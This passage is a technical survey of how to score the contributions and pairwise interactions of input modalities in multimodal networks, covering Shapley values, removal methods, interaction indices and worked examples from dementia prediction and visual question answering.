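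Other papers report similar failures. *Are Multimodal Transformers Robust to Missing Modality?* (2022) gives an F1 score of 23.1 for a multimodal transformer on the film dataset MM-IMDb when only 10% of the text was available, compared with 35.0 for a unimodal model. *Lluna* (2026) describes a similar problem in systems assembled from pretrained unimodal models rather than trained jointly from the start. When inputs are missing, these systems become less accurate than one of the remaining models alone.

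The usual remedy is modality dropout, which removes modalities at random during training. *When More Modalities Hurt* (2026) applies it to a classifier that diagnoses faults in heavy vehicle engines from text, sensor readings and diagnostic trouble codes. In each training batch, each modality has a 20% chance of being replaced with zeros, though at least one always stays. The network can then learn that zeros mean "missing". Covert and colleagues note that the output of a network trained this way with the standard classification loss approximates the probability of each label given only the remaining inputs. V(S) then reflects what the network can do with S, with much less of the disruption caused by removing the other modalities.

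Dropout leaves some coalitions less reliable than others. With three modalities and a 20% dropout rate, a batch contains only the text about 3% of the time (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2). The network is therefore rarely trained on single modalities, even though the score for a modality on its own has a weight of one third in that modality's Shapley value. The engine classifier never trains with all three inputs missing, so V(∅) still has to be set by a convention such as predicting the majority class.

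Dropout can also lower accuracy on complete inputs. In the emotion-recognition model of *AffectVerse* (2026), the performance gap between complete and incomplete inputs was 5.12% without dropout. A dropout rate of 0.30 cut the gap to 0.66% but lowered performance on complete inputs by 1.95%. A rate of 0.15 removed 63% of the gap and lowered performance on complete inputs by 0.57%.

Zheng and colleagues trained and tested their networks under the same pattern of missing data. On a set of 12-lead heart recordings, two architectures lost less than 0.02 in AUC when each lead had a 50% chance of being dropped, while another architecture lost 0.075 on PTB-XL. Heart leads carry much of the same information, which probably explains part of why the smaller losses were so small. A network trained this way is far better suited to modality scoring than one that isn't. If an analyst adds dropout to an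 existing design, the scores describe the newly trained network, not the original.

### Using a modality and needing it

Papers often treat two questions as one: how much does this network use a modality, and how much accuracy would a developer lose by training a new network without it? Let U(1) be the accuracy of a unimodal model trained on modality 1. The leave-one-out drop for modality 2 then splits into two parts:

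V(both) − V(1) = [V(both) − U(1)] + [U(1) − V(1)]

The first bracket is the drop in performance that remains after retraining without modality 2. The second is the additional drop when the existing network, which was trained with modality 2, is not retrained. For early fusion on SNLI, blanking the premise lowers performance by 35 points, and retraining recovers 19 of them, leaving a drop of 16.

The first bracketed term and the whole drop measure different things. A hospital deciding whether to keep paying for a scan needs the first term, because it can train a new model without the scan. If the scanner breaks down tonight, the hospital has to use the existing model, so the whole drop matters.

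A drop of zero is no reason to stop collecting a modality, since the network may simply not have learned to use it.

### Replacing inputs independently or conditionally

Researchers argued about how to replace missing features long before they scored whole modalities. SHAP defines a coalition's value as E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], which requires conditional replacement, where the missing features are drawn from cases that match the known ones. Because conditional distributions are hard to estimate, Lundberg and Lee approximated this value by independent replacement, E[f(x_S, X_rest)], which draws the missing features without regard to the known ones. Shuffling a modality is independent replacement, and generating it from the remaining modalities is conditional replacement.

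*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that the definition should use independent replacement, which had been treated as an approximation, instead of conditional replacement. The paper reasons that a program's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relations in the outside world. An experimenter can therefore find the effect of one input by setting it directly, which leaves the others unchanged. Its example is a model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ on data where the two binary features are always equal. The model never uses x₂. Yet when both features are 1, conditional replacement gives x₂ a Shapley value of ¼, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁, while independent replacement gives it zero.

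The same example applies to modalities in the earlier task, where both modalities are copies of one binary digit that determines the label. Network A uses only the first copy. Network B compares the two copies and guesses when they disagree. Both networks are always right on real data, and V(neither) is 50 throughout.

| Network | Removal method | V(1) | V(2) | φ(1) | φ(2) | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
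| A | zeros or shuffling | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| A | generated from the other copy | 100 | 100 | 25 | 25 | −50 |
| B | zeros or shuffling | 75 | 75 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| B | generated from the other copy | 100 | 100 | 25 | 25 | −50 |
| new networks | retraining | 100 | 100 | 25 | 25 | −50 |

Generated replacements can't distinguish the two networks, because the generator restores the removed information. They also produce a negative cooperation score for network A, which uses only one modality. The replacement must therefore leave the removed information out for a negative score to be evidence that a network can use either input. Zeros and shuffling show that A doesn't use its second input, but they miss the overlap in B, because a wrong digit disrupts B's prediction instead of leaving B with one good copy.

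The objection to independent replacement is that it creates impossible inputs. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives the example of a census record that combines "never married" with "husband". In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) call such records off-manifold, meaning outside the region where real data lie, and argue that a network's behaviour there is uncontrolled. They built an outlier-detection task with 20 features, designed so that the first five made a case unusual. Although the detector was perfectly accurate, independent replacement failed to rank those five highest in a quarter of cases with minimal noise and in two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional replacement made far fewer errors.

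Frye and colleagues also showed that independent replacement can hide a dependence. They fine-tuned an income-prediction network to suppress its use of the "sex" input. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of the data. Independent replacement gave the new network a score of zero for sex, but conditional scores for the two networks were similar. On the causal view, zero may be the correct score, because the network could be inferring sex from the other features instead. However, an auditor looking for discrimination would need to detect that inference.

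Their third experiment compared conditional replacement with retraining. They predicted LSD use from ten yes/no answers about other drugs, training a separate random forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of answers. The resulting Shapley values agreed with those from conditional replacement in a single forest. This is expected in theory for a model that has learned the true probabilities, because averaging its output over the unknown inputs gives the best prediction from the known ones. A network that ignores a useful modality hasn't learned those probabilities, so its conditional scores can't substitute for scores from retraining.

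Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between independent and conditional replacement a "catch-22". Independent replacement tests the model on kinds of data it was not trained on. Conditional replacement requires a different distribution for each subset of features, and its scores depend on which features the analyst includes. For example, if a model uses features B and C, and C is an exact copy of B, listing C as a separate player changes the score of a third feature, A, even though the model's predictions are the same whether or not C is listed. They conclude that Shapley values are suitable for measuring feature importance only in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

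Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that independent and conditional replacement suit different purposes. In a model of loan defaults, they changed applicants' features to the average in order of the features' scores. Predicted risk fell much faster when the scores came from independent replacement, so this version suits an applicant who wants to know what would change the model's decision. In a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, conditional replacement recovered more of the 40, because it also gave credit to genes that the fitted model had left out but that were correlated with genes it used.

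Covert and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, favour conditional replacement because they consider it the only approach consistent with the axioms of probability. But Lundberg and Lee had also argued, in the earlier paper, that the choice depends on the application. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) found no consensus and showed that even accurately computed conditional scores can be manipulated by changing how a model behaves away from real data.

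For modality scores, Chen and colleagues' position is the most useful. The claim that a network ignores its images is about the network, so independent replacement is the natural choice. The off-manifold objection still applies, especially when the modalities are two recordings of one event, such as a voice and its transcript. It does not apply when the modalities are statistically independent, as in the XOR task, because every combination then occurs in real data and the two kinds of replacement are the same.

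### Credit for a modality that was never observed

In hospital records, a modality is often missing before the analyst removes anything. Of the 763 participants in an Alzheimer's research cohort examined in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026), 382 had no amyloid PET scan. A network can still make a prediction for such a patient if the software fills in a substitute for the scan, but the Shapley calculation then treats the substitute like any other input. If the prediction with the substitute differs from the prediction with the reference value that represents absence from a coalition, the missing scan receives credit, which Kamalov calls phantom attribution.

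Kamalov measured phantom attribution in the 307 participants with complete data, 91 of whom progressed from mild cognitive impairment to Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. The networks predicted that outcome from six modalities. Kamalov always kept cognitive tests and demographics, and hid every non-empty subset of the other four (MRI, amyloid PET, spinal fluid and genotype) in turn, giving 15 patterns. The scores divided the predicted probability among the modalities, and phantom attribution was the share of total credit, ignoring signs, that went to hidden modalities.

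| How the network handled a missing modality | Phantom share (%) | AUC with modalities missing |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple imputation (20 generated versions) | 22.6 | 0.892 |
| Training-set mean | 17.8 | 0.881 |
| Learned placeholder | 13.5 | 0.893 |
| Modality left out of the input sequence | 13.1 | 0.895 |
| Mean plus a "missing" flag | 11.7 | 0.897 |

All five methods were about equally accurate, so accuracy did not reveal their differences in phantom credit. The share of phantom credit rose with the number of missing modalities, from 5–10% with one missing to 28–45% with all four missing.

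These figures use randomly drawn training participants as the reference. When Kamalov used the training-set mean instead, mean imputation appeared to have no phantom attribution, because the substitute and the reference were identical and swapping them could not change the prediction. A score of exactly zero for a missing modality may therefore mean only that the substitute matches the reference.

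Kamalov suggests that some of the credit reflects invented values and some reflects information in the fact that a test is missing, and says the two cannot be separated with these data. The second explanation seems weak here, since the networks learned from complete records with modalities hidden by design. Another possible cause is a mismatch between the substitute and the reference, because a network with a learned placeholder can infer a likely outcome from the other tests, whereas the random reference ignores them. The study covers 307 unusually well-documented patients from one cohort, so the percentages may not carry over to other settings.

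The simplest way to avoid crediting a modality that was never measured is to leave it out of the Shapley game. For a patient without a PET scan, the players are the modalities that the clinic measured, and their Shapley values add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. Because changing the set of players changes each modality's share, the analyst should report these scores separately for each pattern of missing data.

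### Choosing a removal method

The choice follows from the question that the scores are meant to answer.

| Question | Removal method | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if this input fails in service? | whatever the deployed system will send, such as zeros | confirm what the system really sends |
| Does this network rely on what the modality contains? | shuffling, or the network's own missing-input signal if it trained with modality dropout | compare each V(S) with a model trained on S alone |
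| Would a new network need this modality? | retraining on each subset | repeat with several random seeds |
| What does the network usually output, given the known inputs? | generated replacement | test the generator on held-out data |

A paper should report its scores under at least two removal methods, because a single set of scores does not show how much the replacement affected them. Zeros and shuffling are convenient for an existing network because neither requires training. Agreement between them suggests that the fill-in value is not distorting the scores, but it can't rule out a shared error, as when both give network B in the earlier example a cooperation score of zero. Retraining on each subset is a better second method if there is enough compute. A large cooperation score that shrinks sharply after retraining may mostly reflect disruption, and one that changes sign should not support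 any claim about whether the modalities complement each other.

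## Three or more modalities and their pairwise interactions

With three modalities, the contribution score is a weighted average of four gains:

φ(1) = ⅓ [V(1) − V(none)] + ⅙ [V(1,2) − V(2)] + ⅙ [V(1,3) − V(3)] + ⅓ [V(1,2,3) − V(2,3)]

Hu and colleagues give this formula in an appendix, divided as usual by the full accuracy. Cooperation is harder to extend because two modalities may complement each other when the third is missing but duplicate each other when it is present, and some gains may appear only when all three are present.

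### How many runs the scores need

Exact scores for n modalities require the accuracy of all 2ⁿ coalitions, so three modalities require 8 accuracies and six require 64. Pairwise interactions use the same accuracies as the contributions, so they require no further runs.

If one pass over the test set takes a minute, exact scores take about an hour for six modalities, 17 hours for ten and 23 days for fifteen. Most multimodal networks are at the low end of this range. Kamalov computed exact values for six modalities in the dementia study. In *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026) scored networks that predict the survival of brain-tumour patients from tissue slides and gene activity. Evaluating four coalitions for each of 575 patients took about three minutes on one consumer graphics card. They describe five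 or more modalities as non-trivial, but at that speed the 32 coalitions for five modalities would take less than half an hour.

The removal method can change the number of runs. Shuffling with five replacements per example multiplies it by about five. Retraining on every subset, as Chandy and colleagues do, takes much more computation because six modalities require training 63 predictors.

Sampling becomes necessary with dozens of players, which usually means the analyst has divided the modalities into smaller pieces. Swift and colleagues gave up on scoring individual tissue-slide patches because it would have taken more than 50,000 runs per patient. *MultiSHAP* (2025) treats image patches and words as players and estimates the interaction of each patch with each word from randomly sampled coalitions.

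The simplest way to estimate contributions by sampling is to average each modality's gain over randomly drawn orders of arrival instead of all of them. The gains within each order sum exactly to V(N) − V(∅), so the estimates do too. The individual estimates are noisy, and halving their error takes four times as many orders.

### The Shapley interaction index

Take two modalities, i and j, and let T be any coalition of the others. The cooperation of i and j in the presence of T is

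C(i,j | T) = V(T ∪ {i,j}) − V(T ∪ {i}) − V(T ∪ {j}) + V(T).

This is the two-modality cooperation score with T left intact throughout. The Shapley interaction index is its weighted average over every possible T:

I(i,j) = Σ ( |T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ) × C(i,j | T)

With two modalities, T can only be empty, so the index equals C. With three, the index is the plain average of the pair's cooperation with the third modality absent and with it present. With four, the pair's cooperation is weighted by ⅓ when both other modalities are absent, ⅙ for each case with one present, and ⅓ when both are present.

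In the invented review classifier, no pair's cooperation depends on the third modality, so each pair's index equals its joint term in the breakdown: −12 points for transcript and soundtrack, +6 for soundtrack and frames, and 0 for transcript and frames.

As with two modalities, the index measures how much more modality i contributes when modality j is available. It equals i's contribution in a game where j is always present minus its contribution in a game where j is always absent.

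Hu and colleagues define their cooperation score differently. They merge the pair into a single player, compute that player's Shapley value, and subtract the value that each member has in the game without the other. The result is the same index, as three steps show:

1. Merging modalities 1 and 2 leaves n − 1 players. The merged player's value is Σ w(T) [V(T ∪ {1,2}) − V(T)], where w(T) is the weight in the index above.
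2. Dropping modality 2 also leaves n − 1 players, so the weights are the same. Modality 1 has the value Σ w(T) [V(T ∪ {1}) − V(T)], and modality 2 has the matching value when modality 1 is dropped.
3. Subtracting both from the merged player's value leaves, for each T, w(T) × [V(T ∪ {1,2}) − V(T ∪ {1}) − V(T ∪ {2}) + V(T)], which is w(T) × C(1,2 | T).

SHAPE's score for a pair is thus the Shapley interaction index, before any division by accuracy.

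Partial information decomposition, an alternative from information theory, splits the information that the inputs carry about the label into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. It measures redundancy and synergy separately, so they don't offset each other, but it is hard to extend beyond two modalities. The survey *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) reports that nearly all practical estimators for the decomposition handle exactly two inputs, and that the general problem for four or more remains largely unsolved.

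### Scoring three modalities at once

Hu and colleagues' definition also allows sets larger than a pair. For all the modalities of a three-modality network, it gives

C(1,2,3) = V(1,2,3) − V(1) − V(2) − V(3) + 2 V(none).

The total cooperation among three modalities is the network's gain from using them together minus the sum of its gains from each one alone. It includes both the cooperation within each pair and the cooperation that appears only when all three are present, and these two parts can have opposite signs.

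Two hypothetical networks each take three inputs and perform a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy. The first is always right when it has at least two of its inputs, and the second only when it has all three. With fewer inputs than they need, both have 50% accuracy.

| | Any two inputs suffice | All three inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one input | 50 | 50 |
| Accuracy with two inputs | 100 | 50 |
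| Accuracy with three inputs | 100 | 100 |
| Contribution of each modality | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| SHAPE score for all three at once | +50 | +50 |
| Cooperation of a pair, third absent | +50 | 0 |
| Cooperation of a pair, third present | −50 | +50 |
| Shapley interaction index of each pair | 0 | +25 |

The two networks have identical modality contributions and three-way SHAPE scores, even though one broken sensor does no harm to the first and reduces the second to guessing. The pair indices do distinguish them, but the first network's index of zero does not show the most useful fact about it, which is that any two inputs cooperate when the third is absent and one of them becomes redundant when the third is present. With three modalities, each pair index combines only these two cooperation values, so a paper can easily report both.

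The purely three-way part is a pair's cooperation with the third modality present minus its cooperation with the third absent. It is −100 for the first network and +50 for the second, whichever pair is used.

### Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap

The contributions already sum to the whole gain over the baseline, so adding the pair indices gives the wrong total unless those indices sum to zero. Two alternatives divide the gain among both single modalities and pairs. With three modalities, each alternative assigns a pair a weighted average of the same two cooperation values as before.

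*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) gives each single modality only the gain it brings alone, V(i) − V(none). The pairs share any gain that arises only when three or more modalities are combined. With three modalities, a pair's score is ⅔ of its cooperation when the third is absent plus ⅓ of its cooperation when the third is present.

They object that the older index exaggerates interactions. If a network needs all n modalities, the older index gives each pair 1/(n − 1) of the gain, so the pairs together receive n/2 times the gain. With four modalities, that is twice the actual gain. They also find it strange that the older index gives every pair zero under majority rule, which for three players is the network where any two modalities suffice.

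The table above suggests a defence of that zero. The older index distinguishes a network with a spare input from one with none, whereas Shapley–Taylor gives every pair 16.7 points and every single modality no points in both networks.

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) fits the scores by regression. It predicts each V(S) as the sum of the scores of the single modalities and pairs in S, and minimises the weighted squared error while matching the empty and full coalitions exactly. When all three inputs are needed, each pair gets +25 and each single modality gets −8.3. The predictions miss each of the six one- and two-input accuracies by 8.3 points. Shapley–Taylor predicts the three single-input accuracies exactly but misses the three two-input accuracies by 16.7 points each.

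For three modalities, Faith-Shap gives each pair the same score as the Shapley interaction index. With four or more, their weights differ. For four modalities, Faith-Shap's weights are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, while the Shapley interaction index uses ⅓, ⅙, ⅙ and ⅓.

The gap between interaction indices can become large with many players. In an example from Tsai and colleagues, 11 people share a task that needs at least two. Each person adds one unit of output, and each pair reduces output by 0.1 units on average through failures to cooperate. An interaction close to −0.1 per pair therefore seems right. Faith-Shap gives −0.091, the Shapley interaction index gives 0, and Shapley–Taylor gives +0.1, which has the wrong sign.

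| | Shapley interaction index | Shapley–Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for three modalities (third absent, third present) | ½, ½ | ⅔, ⅓ | ½, ½ |
| Score of a single modality | its Shapley value | its gain alone | set by regression |
| Singles and pairs sum to the total gain | no | yes | yes |

For a network with three modalities, publishing the eight accuracies, one for each subset of modalities, matters more than which index is used, because readers can compute all three versions from them. With four or more modalities, Faith-Shap is better for reporting single modalities and pairs in one table with a meaningful total. The Shapley interaction index is better for comparison with SHAPE scores.

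### The factor of one half

Some papers report half of the Shapley interaction index under the same name. The halving makes sense in a square table with one row and one column per modality, where each pair occupies two cells. If each cell holds half of the interaction and the diagonal holds the main effects, the whole table adds up to the gain over the baseline. The main effect is what remains of a contribution after its share of the interactions is taken out:

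main effect of i = φ(i) − ½ Σ I(i,j), summed over the other modalities j.

With two modalities this is V(i) − V(none), and with three it equals Faith-Shap's single score. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores images and text, and reports the two main effects and the undivided interaction separately.

*MSCR* (2026), which proposes a training method for multimodal networks, describes the main effect as the Shapley value minus the modality's interactions with the others, without a factor of ½. This is correct only if the interactions have already been halved. Combining one paper's contributions with another's interactions can therefore produce errors with no visible sign.

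Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a model that adds 1 for each of three features that is present and a further c when all three are present. They print a main effect of 1 − c/3, but their own formula, which includes a factor of ½, gives 1 − c/6.

The slip in Swift and colleagues matters more for published scores. Their two-modality formula includes a ½ that their general formula lacks. In their worked example, a model gives a patient a risk score of 0 with neither input, 0.4 from the tissue slide, 0.6 from gene activity and 1.05 from both. They report main effects of 0.425 and 0.6 and an interaction of 0.025, which sum to 1.05. But by their formula, the second main effect should be 0.625. The two main effects then already sum to 1.05, because they are full Shapley values that include the interaction, so adding 0.025 counts part of it twice.

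A consistent split has main effects of 0.4 and 0.6 and an interaction of 0.05, which makes the interaction 4.8% of the total, twice the 2.4% in the paper. Percentages from InterSHAP, a score based on a model's outputs, are comparable only between papers that treat the ½ the same way.

### A worked example: predicting dementia

The October 2026 paper *Lluna* reports a network's performance on every combination of three inputs (MRI scans, PET scans and clinical assessments). Few papers report this, and it makes exact scores possible. The network uses data from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) to predict which people with mild cognitive impairment will receive a dementia diagnosis within about three years.

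The models tested included Gemma 4 12B, an open-weight model from Google. The researchers left the model unchanged and fitted a simple classifier to its internal representation of each patient. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two classes. The last row is an assumption, since any constant answer scores 50%.

| Inputs left intact | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
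| MRI, PET, clinical | 90.00 |
| MRI, PET | 50.00 |
| MRI, clinical | 53.75 |
| PET, clinical | 57.50 |
| MRI | 42.50 |
| PET | 51.25 |
| clinical | 50.00 |
| none | 50.00 |

The contribution of MRI is

φ(MRI) = ⅓ (42.5 − 50) + ⅙ (50 − 51.25) + ⅙ (53.75 − 50) + ⅓ (90 − 57.5) = 8.75.

The same calculation gives 15 for PET and 16.25 for the clinical data. The three contributions sum to 40, the gain over guessing.

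For MRI and PET, cooperation is 50 − 42.5 − 51.25 + 50 = 6.25 without the clinical data and 90 − 53.75 − 57.5 + 50 = 28.75 with them. The index is the average of the two, 17.5. The index is 22.5 for MRI with clinical data and 17.5 for PET with clinical data. For every pair, cooperation is 22.5 points higher when the third input is present, so more than half of the 40-point gain appears only when the model has all three inputs.

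There are two reasons to doubt the results, which suggest that this model combines its inputs extremely well. The less serious one is that the test set is small. Only 10 of its 50 people developed dementia, so misclassifying one of those 10 lowers balanced accuracy by 5 points. If the model had misclassified one more of them using only MRI and clinical data, PET would have overtaken clinical data as the largest contributor. The ranking of the three inputs is therefore very unreliable, but the fall from 90 to below 60 is too large to be explained by the small test set.

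The more serious doubt arises because the researchers fitted the classifier only on patients with complete data, then removed inputs at test time. A classifier scores exactly 50% if it gives everyone the same answer, which is likely when the representation no longer resembles anything from training.

*Lluna* partially tests this explanation with a second classifier, fitted on patients with complete and incomplete inputs, for another model, Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, but not for Gemma. The scores below are calculated from the published balanced accuracies, again using 50% as the accuracy with no inputs. The last row is the paper's own system, also called Lluna, which combines nine frozen single-modality models and is trained on incomplete inputs.

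| Model | MRI | PET | Clinical | MRI–PET | MRI–clinical | PET–clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, complete patients only | 8.8 | 15.0 | 16.3 | +17.5 | +22.5 | +17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, complete patients only | 11.9 | 1.9 | 12.5 | +1.9 | +23.1 | +3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, incomplete patients added | −1.3 | 1.3 | 31.3 | 0.0 | −2.5 | −10.0 |
| Lluna (mean of five runs) | 10.9 | 18.3 | 8.8 | −8.6 | −11.6 | −19.4 |

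Qwen's largest interaction, between MRI and clinical data, falls from +23.1 to −2.5 when the classifier changes, although the underlying model is the same in both rows. Clinical data alone gave 50% with the first classifier and 87.5% with the second, which is more than all three inputs gave together. The apparent cooperation arose almost entirely because the first classifier could not handle missing inputs.

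Gemma's positive interactions probably have the same cause. Lluna scores 88% on complete patients, almost the same as Gemma, but all three of its interactions are negative. It reaches 76% from MRI alone and 87.25% from PET alone. A hospital that read Gemma's interaction scores as a fact about the disease would wrongly conclude that the three tests are useless on their own.

### Lluna's own scores

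The researchers also computed exact contributions and pair interactions for their own system, using the undivided index. For classification tasks, they replaced accuracy with the natural logarithm of the probability that the system assigned to the correct answer, measured in nats. A gain of one nat multiplies that probability by e, about 2.72, while a gain of 0.01 nats raises it by about 1%. They assumed that all answers were equally probable when the system had no inputs.

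On WorldSense, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos, subtitles contribute −0.007 nats on average. This is close to zero even though the system uses them. Their interactions with the soundtrack and with the picture are both about +0.029 nats. Subtracting half of each interaction from the average contribution leaves a main effect of −0.036 nats, so subtitles tend to hurt on their own, but their interactions with the other two modalities offset most of the loss.

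Contributions also vary widely around the average. Subtitles contribute the most of the three modalities on 53% of the questions, and their median contribution is +0.035. The logarithm has no lower limit, so a few questions on which subtitles make the system confidently wrong can cancel many small gains.

These effects are small on WorldSense, where the three contributions add up to only 0.019 nats and the system answers 33% of three- and four-choice questions correctly. The positive interactions occur on only 52% of the questions.

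The mean interaction can have the opposite sign from the interaction in most examples. In a heart-murmur task with recordings from four places on the chest, the aortic and pulmonary recordings have a mean interaction of +0.235 nats, which suggests cooperation, but the median is −0.113 and the interaction is positive for only 44% of the test examples. Papers that use log probabilities as the score should report the median with the mean.

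On ADNI, the interaction between PET and clinical data has a mean of −0.174 nats and a median of −0.369, and it is negative for 78% of the people tested. Each input helps, with mean contributions of 0.178 nats for PET and 0.231 for clinical data, but they help less together than their separate gains would suggest. Balanced accuracy shows the same pattern, falling from 87.25% with PET alone to 82.25% when clinical data are added. That drop is equivalent to missing one more of the 10 people who developed dementia.

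## What unimodal baselines, ablation and other simpler measures miss

Most papers on multimodal networks use simpler checks than Shapley values. They compare the network with models trained on one modality, or remove an input and report the loss in accuracy. *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (2025) calls the second check a common strategy and gives the example of replacing the audio with silence, white noise or another recording. Both checks take little compute and are sometimes all an analyst needs.

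### Unimodal models

A unimodal model shows how much of a task one modality can solve alone, which makes it a good test of a dataset. In SocialIQ, a model receives a video, a question about a social situation in it and a proposed answer, and must judge whether the answer is right. Gat and colleagues trained a classifier on the answers alone and got 68.65% accuracy, compared with 67.38% for their best network with all the inputs and 64.84% for the dataset's original baseline. A sentiment classifier never trained on SocialIQ got 66.70%, because the right answers tend to sound positive and the wrong ones negative.

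A unimodal model's score is a poor guide to how a multimodal network uses its inputs. On SNLI, a model trained on hypotheses alone reaches 66.32%, but the early-fusion network reaches only 47.34% when the premise is blank. A gain over the unimodal models is also weak evidence of cross-modal cooperation. Hessel and Lee (2020) point out in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* that such gains are often small and can come from random seeds, tuning or the number of models tried. A multimodal network may also process each input better than the unimodal models do.

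### Solo gains and leave-one-out drops

Removing inputs from the network itself avoids this problem. For modality 1, the solo gain is V(1) − V(neither), and the leave-one-out drop is V(both) − V(2). By the definition of C, the drop is larger than the solo gain by exactly the cooperation score. The Shapley value is the average of the two:

φ(1) = solo gain + ½ C = leave-one-out drop − ½ C.

The joint gain, V(both) − V(neither), equals the two solo gains plus C. Adding up the solo gains leaves cooperation out, and adding up the drops counts it twice. For early fusion on SNLI, using the coalition accuracies reconstructed earlier, the results in percentage points are:

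| Measure | Premise | Hypothesis | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo gain | 0.1 | 14.0 | 14.1 |
| Shapley value | 17.6 | 31.5 | 49.1 |
| Leave-one-out drop | 35.1 | 49.1 | 84.2 |

The network gains 49.1 points over guessing. Someone who saw only the solo gains would think the premise was useless, and someone who saw only the drops would credit the two sentences with a total of 84 points. When modalities overlap, solo gains add up to too much and drops to too little. For example, if two modalities are identical copies and each determines the label, each has a solo gain of 50 points and a drop of zero, although the joint gain is 50.

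The hypothesis scores 13.95 points higher than the premise in every row. With two modalities, the gap between the scores is always V(1) − V(2), whichever measure the analyst uses. If a paper claims only that text matters more than images to a network, Shapley values can't change that conclusion, but they do change the size of each score and the ratio between them.

With three or more modalities, the simpler measures can also rank the modalities differently. In the dementia results for Gemma 4 12B, PET has the largest solo gain (1.25 points), but clinical data have the largest drop when removed (40 points) and the largest Shapley value. With three modalities, a modality's Shapley value is one third its solo gain, one third its drop, and one third its average gain when added to just one of the other two.

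With two modalities, reporting only the accuracy drops saves almost no computation. Removing modality 2 leaves modality 1 alone, so the runs that give the two drops also give the two solo gains, apart from V(neither), which can be computed by counting the labels. With six modalities, the drops need only 7 accuracies, while exact Shapley values need 64.

### The statisticians' case for the plain drop

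Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, prefer the leave-one-out drop from the full model even when computation is no concern. They study single features rather than modalities, and they refit the model without the feature instead of replacing its value. In their setting too, the Shapley value is a weighted average of leave-one-out drops over every smaller model. They conclude that Shapley values "have little to offer beyond" the drop from the full model.

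One of their objections is that most of the smaller models predict badly, so it is unclear why a feature's performance in them matters. For modalities, this depends on how the model is used. A hospital often has patients with only one or two of the scans, so the smaller coalitions occur in practice. The objection is stronger for a video model that will always receive both sound and picture.

They also find the Shapley value hard to interpret. A drop of 7.2 means that prediction error rises by 7.2 when the feature is removed, but a Shapley value of 7.2 has no comparably direct meaning, and a score ten times larger need not mean a feature is ten times more important. This criticism is fair, because the SNLI premise's Shapley value of 17.6 points doesn't correspond to any single change an engineer could make to the network's inputs. It is the average of a gain of 0.1 and a loss of 35.1, which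 are each easier to explain.

Their third complaint is that Shapley values don't solve the problem of correlated features, though some papers had suggested they do. If an outcome depends on one feature and the dataset holds d identical copies of it, each copy has a drop of zero and a Shapley value of only 1/d of the total. Both measures can therefore make an important feature look unimportant. Their preferred remedy is to divide the drop by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict, but with exact copies this divides zero by zero. For two modalities, a negative C shows the overlap directly, provided the network can use either copy.

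*Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) also focuses on leave-one-out measures and uses Shapley values only as a benchmark, partly because leave-one-out scores are easier to estimate with a valid margin of error. That advantage mostly disappears when there are only a few modalities and the network is fixed, since an analyst can resample the test examples and recompute all the scores.

### The perceptual score

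The perceptual score of Gat and colleagues is the leave-one-out drop when a modality is removed by shuffling, divided by either of the two denominators described earlier.

Their main experiments used visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a picture. On the VQAv2 dataset, the pretrained transformer LXMERT had an accuracy of 68.97%, which fell to 36.46% with shuffled images and 27.41% with shuffled questions. The two drops add up to 74 points, about twice the 37.55 points by which LXMERT beat the majority-class rate of 31.42%. The double counting is large because most questions make little sense without the matching picture.

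The choice of denominator matters a great deal when the score is compared across types of question. The table shows LXMERT's results for the image:

| Questions | Accuracy (%) | With shuffled images (%) | Drop (points) | Drop as % of accuracy | Drop as % of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 85.30 | 64.58 | 20.72 | 24 | 41 |
| Number | 52.73 | 14.55 | 38.18 | 72 | 47 |
| Other | 60.86 | 16.81 | 44.05 | 72 | 46 |

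For LXMERT, the image matters almost as much on yes/no questions as on other questions when its contribution is measured as a share of the possible gain. The first normalisation seems to support Gat and colleagues' conclusion that models make little use of the image on yes/no questions, but only because accuracy on these questions rarely falls far below 50%.

They also report that newer, more accurate models consistently rely less on images. Their VQAv2 results don't show this trend, because LXMERT is the most accurate of the four models tested and has the largest image drop. The trend does appear in VQA-CP, a version of the data in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. There, three successively more accurate models have image drops of 25.09, 24.29 and 21.43 points.

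CSS, the most accurate of those three, best shows the score's value. On yes/no questions it was right 83.11% of the time with the correct pictures and 82.52% with shuffled ones. CSS creates extra training examples by masking important objects or words and changing the answer, and Gat and colleagues suspected that this helped only by changing how often each answer appeared. In the original training data, for instance, "yes" was never the right answer to a question beginning with "has", but in the test data it usually was. CSS's extra examples made the two answers equally common.

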